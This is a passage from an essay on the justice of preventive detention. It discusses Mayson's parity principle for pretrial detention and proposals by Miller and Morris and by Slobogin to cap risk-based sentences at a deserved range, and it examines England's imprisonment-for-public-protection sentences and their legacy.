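Defendants awaiting trial are a harder case for supporters of detention, because no court has found them guilty. Mayson draws what she calls the parity principle from her example of jailing visitors to a motor vehicle office. Under this principle, the state has no more authority to restrain a defendant for general dangerousness than to restrain an equally dangerous person who faces no charge. The principle doesn't cover detention to stop a defendant from fleeing or threatening witnesses, since those risks arise from the case.

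The fact that a defendant has probably committed a crime doesn't easily justify detaining him while an equally risky person who hasn't been charged stays free. Mayson accepts that a charge can be evidence of danger, but the risk estimate should already include that evidence, so the charge can't be a further reason to treat the two people differently. If the state instead detained the defendant because his probable guilt made his liberty less deserving of protection, it would be taking away his liberty for a crime it hasn't proved. Fewer than 70% of felony arrests in the United States lead to a conviction.

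Larry Laudan and Ronald Allen argue that the state is directly responsible for what a dangerous defendant does after it releases him, because it already had him in custody. Mayson answers with the example of a nurse who goes into quarantine after working with Ebola patients. If she commits an assault a week after leaving, the state isn't to blame for releasing her, because it had no right to keep her. Custody makes the state responsible only if the state had the right to continue it, and whether the state has that right over dangerous defendants is the point in dispute.

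Detaining defendants may also cost less than detaining equally risky people who have not been arrested, because the police have already found the defendants and their time in jail counts towards any later sentence. Mayson estimates that this credit helps to justify detention for only about 6% of defendants, since felonies make up roughly a quarter of criminal cases and about a quarter of felony defendants go to prison. The saving in police work may not last, because governments can increasingly use their databases to find risky people who have not been arrested.

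Mayson claims only that people who reject the parity principle bear a heavier burden of justification, not that she has proved it. Her replies support that claim well. But the principle permits preventive detention of defendants at any level of risk that would justify detaining people who face no charge. She suggests requiring at least a substantial risk of serious violent crime within six months. A government could also comply with the principle by detaining more people who face no charge, so anyone who wants less detention needs a separate argument for a high threshold.

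### Limits within a deserved sentence

Mayson allows that a conviction may give the state more authority to restrain someone. Several compromises rely on that greater authority. Miller and Morris would let a judge consider risk, but never impose a sentence above the range that a convicted person deserves. They use a range because they believe nobody can identify the one just sentence for a crime, only sentences that are not unjust.

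Miller and Morris also require the state to show that the offender belongs to a group with a substantially higher rate of violence than other people with similar crimes and records. In their example, two men have committed the same crime and have the same record. One dropped out of school, while the other has a job and a supportive family waiting for him. If the first man's group is much more violent, Miller and Morris would allow a judge to imprison him but not the other.

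The upper limit prevents the lifelong confinement that von Hirsch feared. It doesn't fully resolve his objection to grossly unequal punishments for equally serious crimes, especially when the difference depends on family and employment. The limit also gives less protection when the range is wide, because a range of one to twenty years restricts the use of predictions far less than a range of three to five.

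Slobogin (2021), in *Preventive Justice*, proposes a similar range but makes the low end the normal release date. A parole board could hold someone longer only if a risk tool showed a high risk of violent crime. Slobogin wants to reduce the prison population. He cites an audit of prisons in three states which estimated that roughly half the prisoners could go free if danger to the community were the only reason for keeping them.

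He also wants officials to have less freedom to depart from the tool's results. A 2016 study found that Virginia judges imprisoned 42% of the offenders for whom the tool had recommended an alternative to prison. A rule that required release would prevent this, but where the tool's threshold is set would then matter more for people just above it.

The table applies these proposals to an invented case in which a robber deserves between three and five years.

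| System | If he is not high risk | If he is high risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Von Hirsch's imagined system** | Leaves when his sentence ends | Stays after his sentence until the prediction changes |
| **Miller and Morris** | Serves a term within the range | May serve longer, up to five years |
| **Slobogin** | Leaves after three years | May stay longer, up to five years |

Under the last two systems, even a man who still seems dangerous goes free after five years. People who find this unacceptable have to defend detention beyond the deserved sentence, and other safeguards then matter more. One safeguard is to try less restrictive measures first, as Floud and Young required. Another is decent conditions, because a man who has finished his punishment shouldn't have to live as though it were continuing. Von Hirsch doubted that comfort would change much, since the man would still lose his liberty,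 carry a stigma and have to live among people who might be dangerous.

Meyerson would require a full hearing with a lawyer, and regular reviews of whether the detention is still lawful. Von Hirsch thought a poor person would also need public money for expert witnesses who could test the state's prediction. Reviews are necessary, but they are difficult because someone in custody has little chance to show how he would behave outside. If the law makes him prove that he is safe, he may stay in custody because he lacks evidence.

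Mayson also raises the possibility of paying everyone detained before trial for their loss of liberty, which other legal scholars had proposed. Extending this to all preventive detention would fit Meyerson's view that the community should carry most of the burden, and it would make governments notice the cost of each additional detention. The state would have to pay everyone it detained, including people who would have offended, because it can't tell them from those who wouldn't. Compensation makes a justified detention fairer, but it can't justify detaining someone, because money wouldn't give back the lost years.

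### England's sentences for public protection

England and Wales tried indefinite detention on a large scale. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 created a sentence called imprisonment for public protection, which courts began using in 2005. A judge set a minimum term as punishment for the crime. After that, the prisoner stayed in prison until the Parole Board decided that his detention was no longer necessary to protect the public. The sentence resembled von Hirsch's imagined system, except that people served the extra time in ordinary prisons.

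According to Bennett's *The social costs of dangerousness*, the Act's public protection rules allowed extended or indefinite detention after a conviction for any of 65 violent and 88 sexual offences, from murder to voyeurism and exposure. A second conviction created a presumption in favour of imprisonment. The Act didn't specify what standard of proof the prosecution had to meet to show that someone was dangerous.

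The assessments were also weakest on serious harm, the risk that mattered most. Bennett, who was a prison manager, reports that the main tool in English prisons predicted reconviction for any offence reasonably well. Over two years, courts reconvicted 26% of the low-risk group and 87% of the high-risk group. But staff fully completed the initial screening for serious harm in only about 60% of cases, and local areas graded that risk inconsistently. The tool also counted housing, employment and money problems, so being poor could make a prisoner look more dangerous.

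A state that makes release depend on prisoners reducing their risk has to give them a realistic chance to do so. Many prisoners in Britain needed to complete courses to persuade the Parole Board that their risk had fallen, but there were too few places. In 2012 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had detained three men arbitrarily after their minimum terms because they couldn't get onto the courses they needed.

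Parliament abolished the sentence in 2012, but only for new convictions. In early 2025 about 2,500 people were still in prison under it. Around 1,000 of them had never been released, and the rest had been released and then recalled, which doesn't require a new conviction. A 2024 law let the Parole Board consider ending supervision three years after a person's first release instead of ten, but it didn't replace the old sentences with fixed terms.

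Anyone still serving the sentence in December 2026 was convicted at least 14 years earlier. A man with a two-year minimum term who has never left prison has spent at least about 12 years there because of what he might do. Under the limit Miller and Morris propose, he would have gone free once he had served the longest sentence he deserved for his crime, even if the Parole Board still thought him dangerous.
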